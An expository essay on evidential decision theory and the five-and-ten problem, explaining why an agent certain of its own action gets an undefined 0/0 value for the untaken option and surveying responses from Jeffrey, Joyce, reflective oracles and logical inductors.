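# Evidential decision theory and the five-and-ten problem when the agent is certain of its own action

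## Evidential decision theory and the choice between two banknotes

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is one of the two leading philosophical theories of rational choice. An agent following EDT chooses the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. The agent supposes that it takes each available action in turn, works out how well things will probably go on that supposition, and picks the action with the best result. Most of the philosophical argument about EDT concerns unusual cases in which an action is a sign of something it does not cause. The five-and-ten problem instead involves a very simple choice, and arises when an agent can predict its own behaviour.

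In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent that can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note and cares only about how much money it gets. They write that it should obviously take the $10. This is uncontroversial because the agent keeps whichever note it takes and the choice affects nothing else. There is no reward for restraint, and no third party has arranged the notes based on a guess about what the agent will do.

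The agent should clearly take the $10. The puzzle is how to state a general rule of choice that leads an agent to do so when it applies the rule while reasoning about its own choice, without the rule's author building in the answer. The case is a severe test despite its simplicity. When a theory gives a strange verdict in a hard case, its defenders can reply that the theory is right and our intuitions are wrong, but it is difficult to imagine anyone defending the choice of the $5 that way.

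### Expected utility on a condition

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in something, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. In the five-and-ten problem the utilities come straight from the money: $5 has utility 5 and $10 has utility 10. (Teachers of the subject often adopt the same convention. A problem set from MIT OpenCourseWare, for example, has students assign value n to any situation in which they net $n.)

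EDT also needs conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. The usual definition is the ratio formula:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

The agent's conditional probability of B given A is the share of the probability it gives to A that falls on cases where B is also true.

An example from the chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* in Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why such a thing is useful in a theory of choice. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, she has no fun, and passing has utility 1 for her and failing −8. If she doesn't study, passing has utility 5 and failing −2. She concludes that she should not study, because not studying is better if she passes (5 against 1) and also if she fails (−2 against −8). Her mistake is to treat passing as equally likely either way, when she is 90% confident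 of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she does not. Weighted by those conditional credences, studying has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying has 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study.

The ratio formula shows where a figure like 90% could come from. Suppose the student has credence 0.6 that she will study, and credence 0.54 that she will both study and pass. Then her credence in passing given that she studies is 0.54 / 0.6 = 0.9. The denominator is her credence about her own choice while she is still making it, which this report calls an act credence.

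EDT applies this method to every decision. If an action A could lead to the outcomes O₁, …, Oₙ, its expected utility is

EU(A) = U(O₁) × P(O₁|A) + … + U(Oₙ) × P(Oₙ|A)

and the agent should choose an action for which this sum is at least as high as for any other. The rule goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*, which first appeared in 1965; Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point to the fifth chapter of the 1983 edition. Jeffrey treated an action as a proposition like any other, something that may turn out true or false. A proposition's utility is an average over the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by how probable each of them is given the proposition. For an action, this average is exactly the expected utility above, so in effect an agent that follows EDT asks which action would be the best news to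 receive about itself.

EDT is attractive partly because it does not need a notion of cause, which philosophers have long disagreed about. It needs only credences, utilities and the ratio formula. But this means it must rely on conditional probability alone to answer the question "what would happen if I did this?". The axiom of Jeffrey's from which the formula follows, as stated in Schwarz's chapter, requires the agent's credence in A to be greater than 0. This requirement is no problem for the student, since she has not made up her mind.

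Suppose the agent has no idea which of the two banknotes it will take and gives credence 0.5 to each action. It is certain that it will get exactly the note it takes. Its credences in the four combinations of action and outcome are then as follows.

| | Gets $5 | Gets $10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes the $5 note** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Takes the $10 note** | 0 | 0.5 |

By the ratio formula, if the agent takes the $10 note, its conditional credence in getting $10 is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and its conditional credence in getting $5 is 0 / 0.5 = 0. The expected utility of taking the $10 note is therefore 10 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 10. The same calculation gives 5 for the $5 note, so the agent takes the $10 note.

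This result doesn't depend on the even split. Suppose the agent is 99% confident that it will take the $5. Its credence in getting $10 given that it takes the $10 note is now 0.01 / 0.01, which is still 1, so the expected utility of taking that note is still 10. The agent therefore takes the $10, contrary to its own prediction. Any positive credence in taking the $10 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, provided that the agent remains sure of getting the note it takes.

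### The rival theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the action with the best expected effects, calculated as if something outside the world set the action. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that uses the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In this version, the agent cuts the links between its action and the action's usual causes, sets the action directly, and works out the consequences.

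The standard case in which the two theories disagree is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put £1,000,000 in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to also take a transparent box containing £1,000. For an agent that is 95% confident in the prediction, Schwarz's chapter gives evidential expected utilities of 950,000 for taking only the closed box and 51,000 for taking both. EDT therefore favours taking only the closed box. CDT favours taking both, because the contents are already settled and the transparent box adds £1,000 either way. Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than fifty years.

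Unlike Newcomb's problem, the choice between the banknotes does not divide EDT and CDT. Taking the $10 note is not a sign of some hidden fact that matters to the agent, and both theories favour the $10 when the agent can apply them. Which theory is right about Newcomb's problem therefore doesn't matter here. The trouble for EDT comes from the relation between an agent and the world that contains it.

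### Agents inside the world

An embedded agent is part of the world it models, so its own action is one of the facts it can predict. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees and acts on only through the screen and controller. He can treat the game as a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. To play well, he compares the outputs of different inputs and chooses the input with the best output. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

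Emmy is inside her environment, and she has no function from actions to outcomes. Her action is another fact about the environment, like the position of the furniture, and she can reason about it in the same way. But she will only ever take one action, so it is no longer clear what it means for her to choose an action that is "better than the rest". This difficulty is enough to produce the five-and-ten problem, although embedded agents have others, such as being smaller than the world they have to model.

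Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Such agents are common in theoretical work. Their main example is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be facing and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across them. Because AIXI is uncomputable, it cannot be part of any environment it considers.

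For Alexei, the choice between the two banknotes is a function that returns 5 for the input "take the $5" and 10 for the input "take the $10". He picks the input with the larger output. Demski and Garrabrant write Emmy's version of the problem as two computer programs, an agent and a world, which can refer to each other's code. The world program returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5. Neither program contains anything random, so the agent's code already determines which number it will return.

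Soares and Fallenstein consider a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment. The procedure will select exactly one action, so it is unclear what actions it "could have taken", or what the world would be like if a deterministic part of it did something that it does not do. The problem is worse for an agent that uses textbook probability theory, which gives every logical truth probability 1. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such an agent should know its own action if it knows its own source code. The worked example stipulated a credence of 0.5, but an agent with good information about itself has no reason to hold that credence.

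Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the problem looks trivial to us because anyone who describes a decision problem already views it from outside, as Alexei does. The description leaves a place for an agent, so we can imagine one agent that takes the $5 and another that takes the $10, and compare how they do. Most of the difficulty was in separating the agent from the rest of the world, and we did that before the agent started to think. Emmy cannot step outside her world to do the same.

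CDT is one attempt to make the cut from within, and has been criticized for it. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate picture of the world would show a mass of transistors or neurons, not a single item called "the agent's action" that one could detach from its causes. In the 2009 blog post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related complaint that Pearl's method requires us to pretend that our actions are divorced from the rest of the universe.

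### Where the problem comes from

The five-and-ten problem grew out of technical notes and online discussion. Demski and Garrabrant cite two sources for it. The earlier is Fallenstein's two-page note *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, from a December 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of artificial agents. Fallenstein did not claim to have invented the problem. The note refers to "what is called" the 5-and-10 problem and links to a comment under Yudkowsky's 2009 post.

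The agents in Fallenstein's note work with proofs and have no credences. They follow a design by Vladimir Slepnev, in which the agent looks for a proof, for each available action, that taking it leads to some definite amount of utility, and then takes the action with the highest amount. Fallenstein contrasts this with a design by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, in which the agent needs only a proof that the action it takes will achieve its goal. This second agent avoids the problem because it never has to consider what would have happened if it had done something else. Slepnev's agent must consider this because it has to compare actions to find the best one. The same diagnosis applies to EDT, which also compares actions and so needs a value for the action that the agent will not take.

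The other source, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017), presents the form of the problem that matters most for EDT. Its agent gets its probabilities from a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences as a market of traders would and improves them over time. The agent uses these probabilities to estimate its utility conditional on outputting 5 and conditional on outputting 10, as EDT prescribes, but this does not guarantee that it learns to take the 10.

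A looser version appears in the entry *5 and 10* in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, where an agent reasons roughly as follows: suppose I choose the $5; I know that I always go for the most money; so the $5 must be more money than the $10, and I should choose it. Each step uses something the agent believes about itself, but the agent is wrong to use its knowledge of how it chooses to work out what its options are worth.

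The underlying question is older than the name "five-and-ten problem". In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) tried to show how genuine choice could exist in a purely mechanical world, and offered models of the reasoning about "what would happen if" that choice requires. In a later talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) imagined a creature inside a computer program that fixes everything the creature will ever do. The creature has tasty fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. It works out that it would fall if it went towards the cliff, so it goes for the fruit. Drescher's point was that this reasoning about the fall is what prevents it. He described the theory in his book as a kind of modified evidentialism, and conceded that he had no full account of the "would" in "would fall".

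The choice between banknotes makes the same demand on an agent in a simpler setting, and people meet it easily. A person asked to choose between $5 and $10 generally knows that she will take the $10. If someone asks what would happen if she took the $5 instead, she may well say something absurd, such as Demski and Garrabrant's example, "I'd have to be blind!" Her answer doesn't affect her choice, because she still ranks the $5 below the $10. An absurd answer can change EDT's ranking, however, because EDT values each note by conditioning on the agent's taking it. Every calculation so far has assumed that the agent gives both actions some positive credence, so none of them covers an agent that already knows which note it will take.

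## Why the value of the untaken action is undefined

Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the $5 note. Its credences in the four combinations of action and outcome are then as follows.

| | Gets $5 | Gets $10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes the $5 note** | 1 | 0 |
| **Takes the $10 note** | 0 | 0 |

The agent's conditional credence in getting $5 if it takes the $5 note is 1 / 1 = 1, so taking it has an expected utility of 5. Taking the $10 note is a zero-probability action, an option to which the agent gives credence 0 because it is certain it will do something else. The ratio formula therefore requires dividing 0 by 0, so EDT assigns no value to taking the $10.

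### The argument in four premises

The failure follows from four assumptions, each of which looks reasonable on its own.

1. The value of an option is the agent's expected utility conditional on taking it.
2. The conditional probability of B given A is the ratio P(A and B) / P(A).
3. The agent is certain that it will take the $5 note.
4. Taking the $10 note is still one of the agent's options.

The agent can take only one note, so its certainty about the $5 leaves credence 0 for the $10. The next step uses what Jeffrey (2004), in *Subjective Probability*, calls the implication rule: if one statement implies another, the first cannot be more probable than the second. "The agent takes the $10 note and gets $10" implies "the agent takes the $10 note", so it also has probability 0. By premise 2,

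P(gets $10 | takes $10) = 0 / 0

Demski and Garrabrant give the same derivation in one line and call the result a divide-by-zero error. Without a conditional probability, premise 1 yields no expected utility for taking the $10 note. But premise 4 means that EDT needs that value, because it cannot recommend either note without comparing the two.

The argument also applies to other decision problems, including Newcomb's problem. EDT's most famous verdict is that the agent in that problem should take only the closed box, but Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say in a footnote to *Functional Decision Theory* that this verdict fails if the agent gives prior probability 1 to taking both boxes.

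Avoiding the conclusion requires giving up at least one premise. CDT gives up premise 1 and calculates an option's value differently, which makes it a rival to EDT rather than a repair. Philosophers who treat conditional probability as basic give up the ratio formula in premise 2. So does anyone who defines the missing value as a limit, namely the value that the formula approaches as the agent's certainty approaches 1.

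Most of the other proposals try to avoid the certainty in premise 3. Some philosophers deny that an agent has any credences about its own options while it is deliberating, so it has no credence of 0 in any of them. A designer could also make the agent slightly unpredictable to itself, for example by having it try every action occasionally, or give it a prior (its credences before it has any evidence) that assigns every action a nonzero probability.

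Premise 4 is the least promising one to drop. If the agent ruled out every action it was certain not to take, its only option would be the $5 note, and it would take the $5.

### From nearly certain to certain

Let p be the agent's credence that it will take the $10 note. As in the earlier examples, p appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the expected utility of taking the note is

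EU(take the $10) = 10 × p / p = 10p / p

| Credence p in taking the $10 | 10p / p | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 / 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 / 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 / 0.000001 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 / 0 | none |

The expected utility of taking the $10 is exactly 10 as long as the agent gives that action any positive probability, however small. At zero probability it is undefined, because the agent has no basis for calculating it. Jessica Taylor stresses in the post *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* that the agent's estimates of conditional expected utility are perfect once it gives the $10 any probability at all. Even an agent that sees only a one-in-a-million chance of taking the $10 will therefore take it.

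Setting the value at p = 0 to 10 because it is 10 everywhere else uses information that the certain agent's credences about its action and its payoff no longer contain. Suppose two agents each have credence 0.01 in taking the $10 note. One believes the note is genuine, and the other believes that anyone who takes it gets nothing. The first agent gives credence 0.01 to taking the note and getting $10, so for it the note's expected utility is 10. The second gives credence 0.01 to taking the note and getting nothing, so for it the expected utility is 0.

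Now suppose both agents become certain that they will take the $5. Each gives credence 1 to taking the $5 and getting $5, and credence 0 to every other combination. Their credences about actions and payoffs are identical, so no formula that uses only those credences can return 10 for the trusting agent and 0 for the suspicious one.

The agent's certainty that it will get whichever note it takes does not give the untaken action a value. The statement "if I take the $10, I get $10" can be given an ordinary probability by reading it as "either I don't take the $10, or I get $10". An agent that is certain it will take the $5 gives this credence 1. But it also gives credence 1 to "either I don't take the $10, or I get nothing", because it is certain that it won't take the $10.

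### Undefined does not mean low

The certain agent's other probabilities are compatible with any value for taking the $10 note. Jeffrey explains conditional probability as the fair price of a conditional bet, in which the buyer gets the price back if the condition fails. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the agent takes the $10 note and gets $10, and nothing if it takes the note and does not get $10. If the agent doesn't take the note, the seller refunds the price. An undecided agent that trusts the note should be willing to pay almost $1 for the ticket. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 is also certain of a refund, so it has no reason to think 99 cents a better or worse price than 1 cent.

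The same thing happens with utilities. Ethan Bolker is the mathematician whose theorem Jeffrey's theory relies on for its foundations. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, writes the desirability of a proposition A as value(A) / prob(A), where value(A) is the sum of the utilities of the cases in which A is true, each multiplied by its probability. Equivalently, the desirability of A is the number x that solves

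x × prob(A) − value(A) = 0

For taking the $5, the equation is x × 1 − 5 = 0, and the only solution is 5. For taking the $10, it is x × 0 − 0 = 0, and every number is a solution.

The value of the untaken action is undefined in the sense that EDT places no constraint on it. EDT does not rank the $10 note below the $5 note, and an agent that treats the missing value as a bad one has added an assumption to the theory. The agent must still act, and what it does depends on details of its design that EDT leaves open. If those details assign a low value to taking the $10, the agent takes the $5, and its belief that it would do so is self-confirming.

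### Jeffrey's convention

Jeffrey had to say something about propositions of probability 0 because, in his theory, propositions in general have desirability, not only actions. Desirability is the weighted average described earlier, so it depends on the agent's probabilities, as Schwarz notes in *A note on the scaling of desirability*. An example is the trivial proposition "I take the $5 or I don't". For an agent certain of taking the $5, the two ways this could be true have weights 1 and 0. If v is the desirability of not taking the $5, the average is 5 × 1 + v × 0 = 5, whatever v is.

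*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, by the philosopher James Joyce (1999), points out that whenever an agent is certain of A, Jeffrey's equation makes A exactly as desirable as the trivial proposition "A or not A" and leaves the desirability of "not A" undefined. Joyce adds that Jeffrey sets the undefined value to 0 by convention.

This convention cannot guide choice, because its result depends on the zero point of the utility scale, which is arbitrary. If the agent measures utility in dollars, the $5 note has utility 5 and the convention assigns the $10 note 0, so the agent takes the $5. If the agent subtracts 10 from every utility, the $5 note has utility −5 and the convention still assigns the $10 note 0, so the agent takes the $10. The agent's preferences are the same on both scales, so a sound rule of choice would select the same note on both.

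Critics of Jeffrey's theory, including the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, had raised a related complaint in the 1970s. They argued that an agent that is sure it will take its favourite option must regard that option as no better than the state of things in general, as though deciding had turned its preference into indifference. Jeffrey (1977) replied to Spohn in the same journal issue, in *A note on the kinematics of preference*. According to Joyce, he distinguished the agent's desirabilities before it decides from its desirabilities afterwards.

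For example, an agent that gives credence 0.5 to taking each banknote values its situation as a whole at 7.5. This value rises to 10 if the agent becomes certain that it will take the $10, and falls to 5 if it becomes certain that it will take the $5. By comparing the values before and after, the agent can regard itself as better or worse off for having decided as it did.

Joyce accepts this, but objects that the agent must still give the same value to every action it is sure it won't take. If there were also a $20 note on the table, an agent certain of taking the $5 could not say that the $20 was a better alternative than the $10, only that it used to think so. Joyce argues that people need such comparisons to justify their choices and should be able to make them from their current point of view, and therefore replaces the ratio in Jeffrey's equation with a kind of conditional probability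 that can be defined even when the condition has probability 0.

The five-and-ten problem is a harder case for Jeffrey's reply than Joyce's examples are. Joyce considers a person who weighed her options before making an irrevocable decision, so she can look back on her earlier valuations. An agent that could predict its action from the start never had such valuations.

### Where the certainty comes from

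How serious the problem is depends partly on why the agent is certain. An event with probability 0 can still happen. If a quantity can vary continuously, standard probability theory gives probability 0 to almost all of its exact values, and one of them will turn out to be correct. *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* points out that scientists routinely condition on such values, as does a navigator who estimates her position from her distance to a landmark. It treats these cases as a reason to look for a more general account than the ratio formula. Alan Hájek likewise complains that the ratio analysis is "mute" whenever the condition has probability 0, even where the conditional probability seems well defined.

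A distance of exactly 5 kilometres has probability 0, but a distance between 4.99 and 5.01 kilometres has a positive probability, so the navigator can see what follows as she narrows the range. The agent cannot do this, because taking the $10 note has no similar range of neighbouring actions around it.

An agent's confidence about its own action might come from evidence of its past behaviour. Suppose it has faced this choice n times and has always taken the $5. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a credence of 1/(n + 2) to its taking the $10 next time. This is 1/1,002 after 1,000 choices and about one in a million after a million. The credence approaches 0 but never reaches it, so the value of taking the $10 remains 10. An agent that started without ruling out the $10 would get 0/0 only by rounding its credence down to 0.

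Soares and Fallenstein object to EDT on the grounds that an agent with complete knowledge of a deterministic world cannot use evidential reasoning to find its best action. They argue that a sufficiently accurate probability distribution over such a world gives probability 0 to every action the agent will not take. Probabilities conditional on those actions are therefore undefined, so the agent has a value only for the action it will take, whichever action that is.

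Here taking the $10 is inconsistent with the facts the agent knows, though it need not be inconsistent in itself. The laws of physics and the earlier state of the world together imply that the agent takes the $5. A world with a slightly different earlier state, in which the agent takes the $10, is coherent, but the agent gives it no credence because it knows that the actual earlier state was different.

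Soares and Fallenstein see a more basic problem than the undefined value. In their view, conditional probabilities can reflect what would lead the agent to take an action, when the agent needs to know what the action would lead to. They accept that making the agent uncertain about its action would be a partial solution, but find it unsatisfactory. An agent might be nearly certain to take a bad action and expect to take the good one only if cosmic rays disrupted it. When it evaluated the good action, it would then also assume that it had been damaged.

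The strictest form of certainty comes from logical omniscience, which textbook probability theory assumes. A logically omniscient agent is certain of every logical truth without having to work it out. By Jeffrey's implication rule, if the agent is also certain of its own source code and the input to that code, it must be certain of the output they imply. It can be certain of this output without a record of its past behaviour or a complete description of the world.

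In this case the alternative is a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate a related idea with two calculators. If one working calculator shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, an observer can be fairly sure that the second will show the same, but not certain, because the circuits or her eyesight could be faulty. A calculator that shows 7337 is improbable, whereas 6288 + 1048 = 7337 is false in every coherent world. Likewise, a faulty machine might pick up the $10 note although its program returned 5, but it is logically impossible for the program to return 10 when run correctly on the same input.

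The arithmetic of 0/0 is the same in all these cases, but a contradiction is much harder to reason from. A theory might cover what an agent should expect if its past behaviour proved a poor guide, or if the world had started out differently, but not what it should expect if a mathematical falsehood were true. Demski and Garrabrant call the reasoning that an embedded agent needs here "counterlogical" because it deals with logically impossible possibilities, and they think this requirement rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals. Alexei, who is outside his video game, never has this problem. He always knows which inputs to a given game yield which outputs, though he may be unsure which game he is playing.

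No real agent is logically omniscient. A program that is still working out which note to take does not yet know its own output, and it seems natural to call it uncertain. Textbook probability theory cannot represent that uncertainty, so an agent needs a different theory of probability to reason with it.

### What causal decision theory does instead

CDT avoids 0/0 because it never divides by an act credence. In the version that uses Pearl's diagrams, the agent has a rule that the money it gets equals the value of the note it takes. It sets the action to "take the $10" and applies the rule, which gives $10 whether its credence in taking that note is 0.5, 0.01 or 0. CDT also still distinguishes the trusting agent from the suspicious one after both have become certain of taking the $5, because the two agents have different rules. However, CDT needs a causal model to get the right answer, and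 part of the appeal of EDT was that it didn't need one.

A CDT agent that began by being certain it would take the $5 would therefore take the $10 and prove itself wrong. If its self-knowledge is accurate, it is certain that it will take the $10, and CDT gives the untaken $5 action the value 5. Taylor counts it in CDT's favour that the theory always produces a defined answer, but points out that in a deterministic world, the laws of physics lead the agent to take the $10, so a physical law must be broken in the imagined world where it takes the $5. Taylor warns that this violation could have important consequences besides the change of action.

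When choosing between two banknotes, the agent can ignore those consequences because it cares only about the money. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which such consequences could matter. Suppose an agent might overheat, and some actions take more computation than others. If the agent considers an action by cutting it off from its causes, it also cuts the action off from the computation that would have produced it, and so leaves out the heat from that computation. Soares and Fallenstein think a causal model could probably represent this problem, but that it is not yet obvious how.

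Taylor finds that EDT and CDT also differ in how they handle an agent that contains a model of itself. A fully Bayesian agent that followed EDT would have to construct every possible world and then condition on its action. Each of these worlds contains a copy of the agent that is also constructing every possible world, so the calculation never ends unless something picks out a consistent answer. CDT avoids this regress, at least when no one in the problem is predicting the agent, because an outside intervention fixes the action in each imagined world and the agent can ignore what its copy there would have decided. An agent that follows EDT conditions on the copy's decision, so it has to settle its beliefs and its action together.

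## How the agent can take the $5 and never find its mistake

If an agent is certain it will take the $5, the simplest way to complete EDT's rule is to have the agent stop with an error, as a calculator does when someone divides by zero. The agent then takes neither note, so its certainty turns out to be false, but anyone watching can see that something has gone wrong.

A designer could instead tell the agent to ignore any option whose expected value is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares do this in their formal statement of EDT, which excludes actions of probability 0. They consider how an agent called Eve, who follows the formula exactly, would act in Newcomb's problem. If Eve is certain that she will take only the closed box, she cannot condition on taking both, so she takes only the closed box. For the same reason, she takes both if she is certain that she will. Her prior is accurate either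 way. They credit Spohn with the point that an extreme enough prior can make an agent like Eve do anything, whatever she knows about the world. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that is certain it will take the $5 therefore takes the $5. If it could also burn both notes, and was certain that it would, it would burn them.

The last possibility is for the agent's program to use a stored value x whenever the division fails. An agent that is certain of taking the $5 then compares 5 with x. If x is 0, it takes the $5. If x is 7, it takes the $10, contrary to its certainty. A stored value of 7 would work well here, because an agent that started out certain of taking the $10 would compare 10 with 7 and also take the $10. But the designer could only have picked 7 by knowing that one note is worth more than $7 and the other less, and the agent was supposed to work this out for itself.

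### Two beliefs that come true

The table shows what happens if the stored value is 0 and the agent starts out certain of one action or the other.

| | Certain it will take the $5 | Certain it will take the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of taking the $5 note** | 5 | 0/0, replaced by 0 |
| **Value of taking the $10 note** | 0/0, replaced by 0 | 10 |
| **What the agent does** | Takes the $5 | Takes the $10 |
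| **What it receives** | $5, as it expected | $10, as it expected |

Both beliefs are self-confirming, because each leads the agent to take the action it predicts. In each column, the agent compares two values and takes the note with the higher one, and everything it was certain of comes true. It would make the same choices if it ignored the option without a value. The agent in the first column ends up $5 worse off than it could have been, but it has no sign of this because it estimated that the other note was worth nothing.

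The agent doesn't discover its mistake through experience. A Bayesian agent learns by conditioning on what it observes, and this agent was already certain that it would take the $5 and receive $5. Conditioning on something that already has probability 1 changes nothing. Conditioning also can't raise a probability from 0, because the probability that a hypothesis and the evidence are both true can't exceed the probability of the hypothesis. After a thousand rounds, the agent has the same beliefs as at the start. Demski and Garrabrant describe the general pattern, in which a bad estimate makes an agent avoid an action, and avoiding the action can remove the feedback that would have corrected the estimate.

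In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, however, Taylor calls the $5 belief extremely unstable, because any positive credence in taking the $10 would correct it. The two descriptions are compatible, because nothing the agent expects to observe will give it that credence.

Yudkowsky and Soares note that their formula for EDT does not cover how the agent arrives at consistent starting beliefs, and that this may not be trivial if the agent has beliefs about its own actions. The table shows that even consistent starting beliefs can also be wrong.

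### An oracle that can answer either way

A reflective oracle is an idealised device that prevents the regress that arises when an agent contains a model of itself. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines it as a device that answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the same device. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

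The random answers let the oracle handle questions that would otherwise be paradoxical. Suppose a program asks whether it will return 1 more than half the time, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, and both answers are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets the condition for all such questions at once. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), some reflective oracles are also limit-computable, meaning an ordinary program can approximate them with guesses that converge on the right answer.

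Fallenstein and colleagues used their reflective oracles to build agents that follow CDT. Taylor suggested that with EDT, the oracle would give arbitrary answers to questions conditional on an event of probability 0. There would then be one oracle with which the agent always takes the $10 and expects bad things from the $5, and another with which it always takes the $5 and expects bad things from the $10. She thought the most natural construction would lead to this, but said she had not checked.

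A small example supports her claim. Suppose the agent values the $5 note at 5 and asks whether it is more than 50% likely to get $10 if it takes the $10 note. If so, the expected utility of taking the $10 note is greater than 5. To ask an ordinary reflective oracle this question, the agent writes a program that simulates the whole situation, including the agent, repeatedly until a run in which the agent takes the $10. The program then returns 1 if that run paid $10 and 0 if it did not. The agent takes the $10 if the oracle answers yes and the $5 if it answers no.

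Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, which is also the probability that the agent takes the $10. If q is 1, the agent takes the $10 and gets $10 in the program's first run. The program returns 1, so yes was the right answer.

If q is between 0 and 1, the program may need many runs, but with probability 1 the agent will eventually take the $10 in one of them, and the program will then return 1. The oracle should therefore have answered yes every time, so q cannot be between 0 and 1.

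If q is 0, the agent never takes the $10 and the program runs forever. The definition of a reflective oracle covers only programs that halt with probability 1, so the oracle can still answer no.

The agent therefore either always takes the $10 or always takes the $5, and the definition of the oracle permits both. Taylor's conditional oracles have a stricter definition, which rules out always taking the $5.

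### A market with one rich trader

Unlike a reflective oracle, which is a theoretical device, a logical inductor is a program that a computer could run in principle. It lets an agent be uncertain about the results of its own unfinished calculations, which textbook probability theory does not allow.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a logical inductor as a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price on a given day is the sentence's probability that day. If a share in the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 costs 10 cents, the claim's probability is 0.1. A theorem prover produces a growing list of settled sentences. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares, and the market is a logical inductor if no reasonably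 fast trader can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that a computable procedure can meet this standard, and that many good habits of reasoning follow from meeting it. If a fast program could spot a pattern in some class of sentences, a trader could use the pattern to make money until the prices reflected it. The longer paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), presents the theory as a first step towards models of agents that must reason about themselves with limited deductive ability, so the five-and-ten problem is a natural test of it.

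Logical inductors are "non-dogmatic", but this result does not prevent the problem. Non-dogmatism means that any sentence the background theory cannot refute keeps a probability above 0 however long the market runs. The sentence "the agent outputs 10 on day 50" is about a computation that finishes, so if the agent outputs 5 on that day, the theorem prover can refute the sentence, and its probability goes to 0.

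In Garrabrant's example from *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an agent applies EDT to the choice every day, using the market's prices as its credences. With at least one logical inductor, the agent does not learn to output 10, because one trader starts with most of the market's money and spends it on conditional contracts.

A conditional contract, like Jeffrey's conditional bet, is void if its condition fails. A comment under the post explains that traders can build one from ordinary shares by following the definition of conditional probability. Suppose the rich trader wants the market to treat the $10 note as nearly worthless. It sells one share in "the agent takes the $10 and gets $10" and buys a hundredth of a share in "the agent takes the $10". If the agent takes the $10 and gets $10, the trader owes $1 and collects 1 cent, so it loses 99 cents on the settlement.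 If the agent takes the $5, both shares are worthless, so the trader owes and collects nothing.

The trader repeats this until the first price is 1% of the second. The market's probability of getting $10, given that the agent takes the $10, is then 0.01. If the only other possibility is getting nothing, taking the $10 has an expected utility of 0.1. The agent therefore takes the $5, which voids the contracts that would have ruined the trader. The trader also bets on what happens if the agent takes the $5, but those bets are accurate, so the trader loses no money and can do the same the next day.

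Better-informed traders would bet the other way, but they don't have enough money to move the price much. They can't earn it from these contracts either, because a void contract pays no winnings. The argument assumes that the theorem prover settles each day's result before the next day's trading. If it is slower, Garrabrant says, the trader can use the same trick on days spaced further apart.

The agent can fail this way even if it gives taking the $10 a positive credence. In the textbook calculation, any positive credence gives the right value, but the prices in a logical inductor satisfy the laws of probability only in the long run. On any particular day, the price of "takes the $10 and gets $10" can be far too low compared with the price of "takes the $10", even if both are positive.

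A reply in the comments describes a fix. The agent would handle this example correctly if the market had to obey propositional logic and give probability 1 to everything the theorem prover had already proved. The prover can easily show that if the agent outputs 10, it gets 10. The share in "takes the $10 and gets $10" must then have the same price as the share in "takes the $10". As long as this price is above 0, the conditional probability is 1 and the rich trader cannot change it.

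The cure works because the payoffs are easy to prove. According to the same reply, Garrabrant is really interested in problems where the agent doesn't have enough computing power to prove what follows from each action, and must generalise from experience instead. For example, if the notes were in sealed envelopes, the agent could not use consistency to work out what was in an envelope it had never opened.

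The example shows that some logical inductor fails, but one reader wondered in a comment whether an adversary with most of the money is representative. The reply was that these markets are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to look at the worst case, and that problems found this way probably correspond to real ones, although whether they do is a difficult question.

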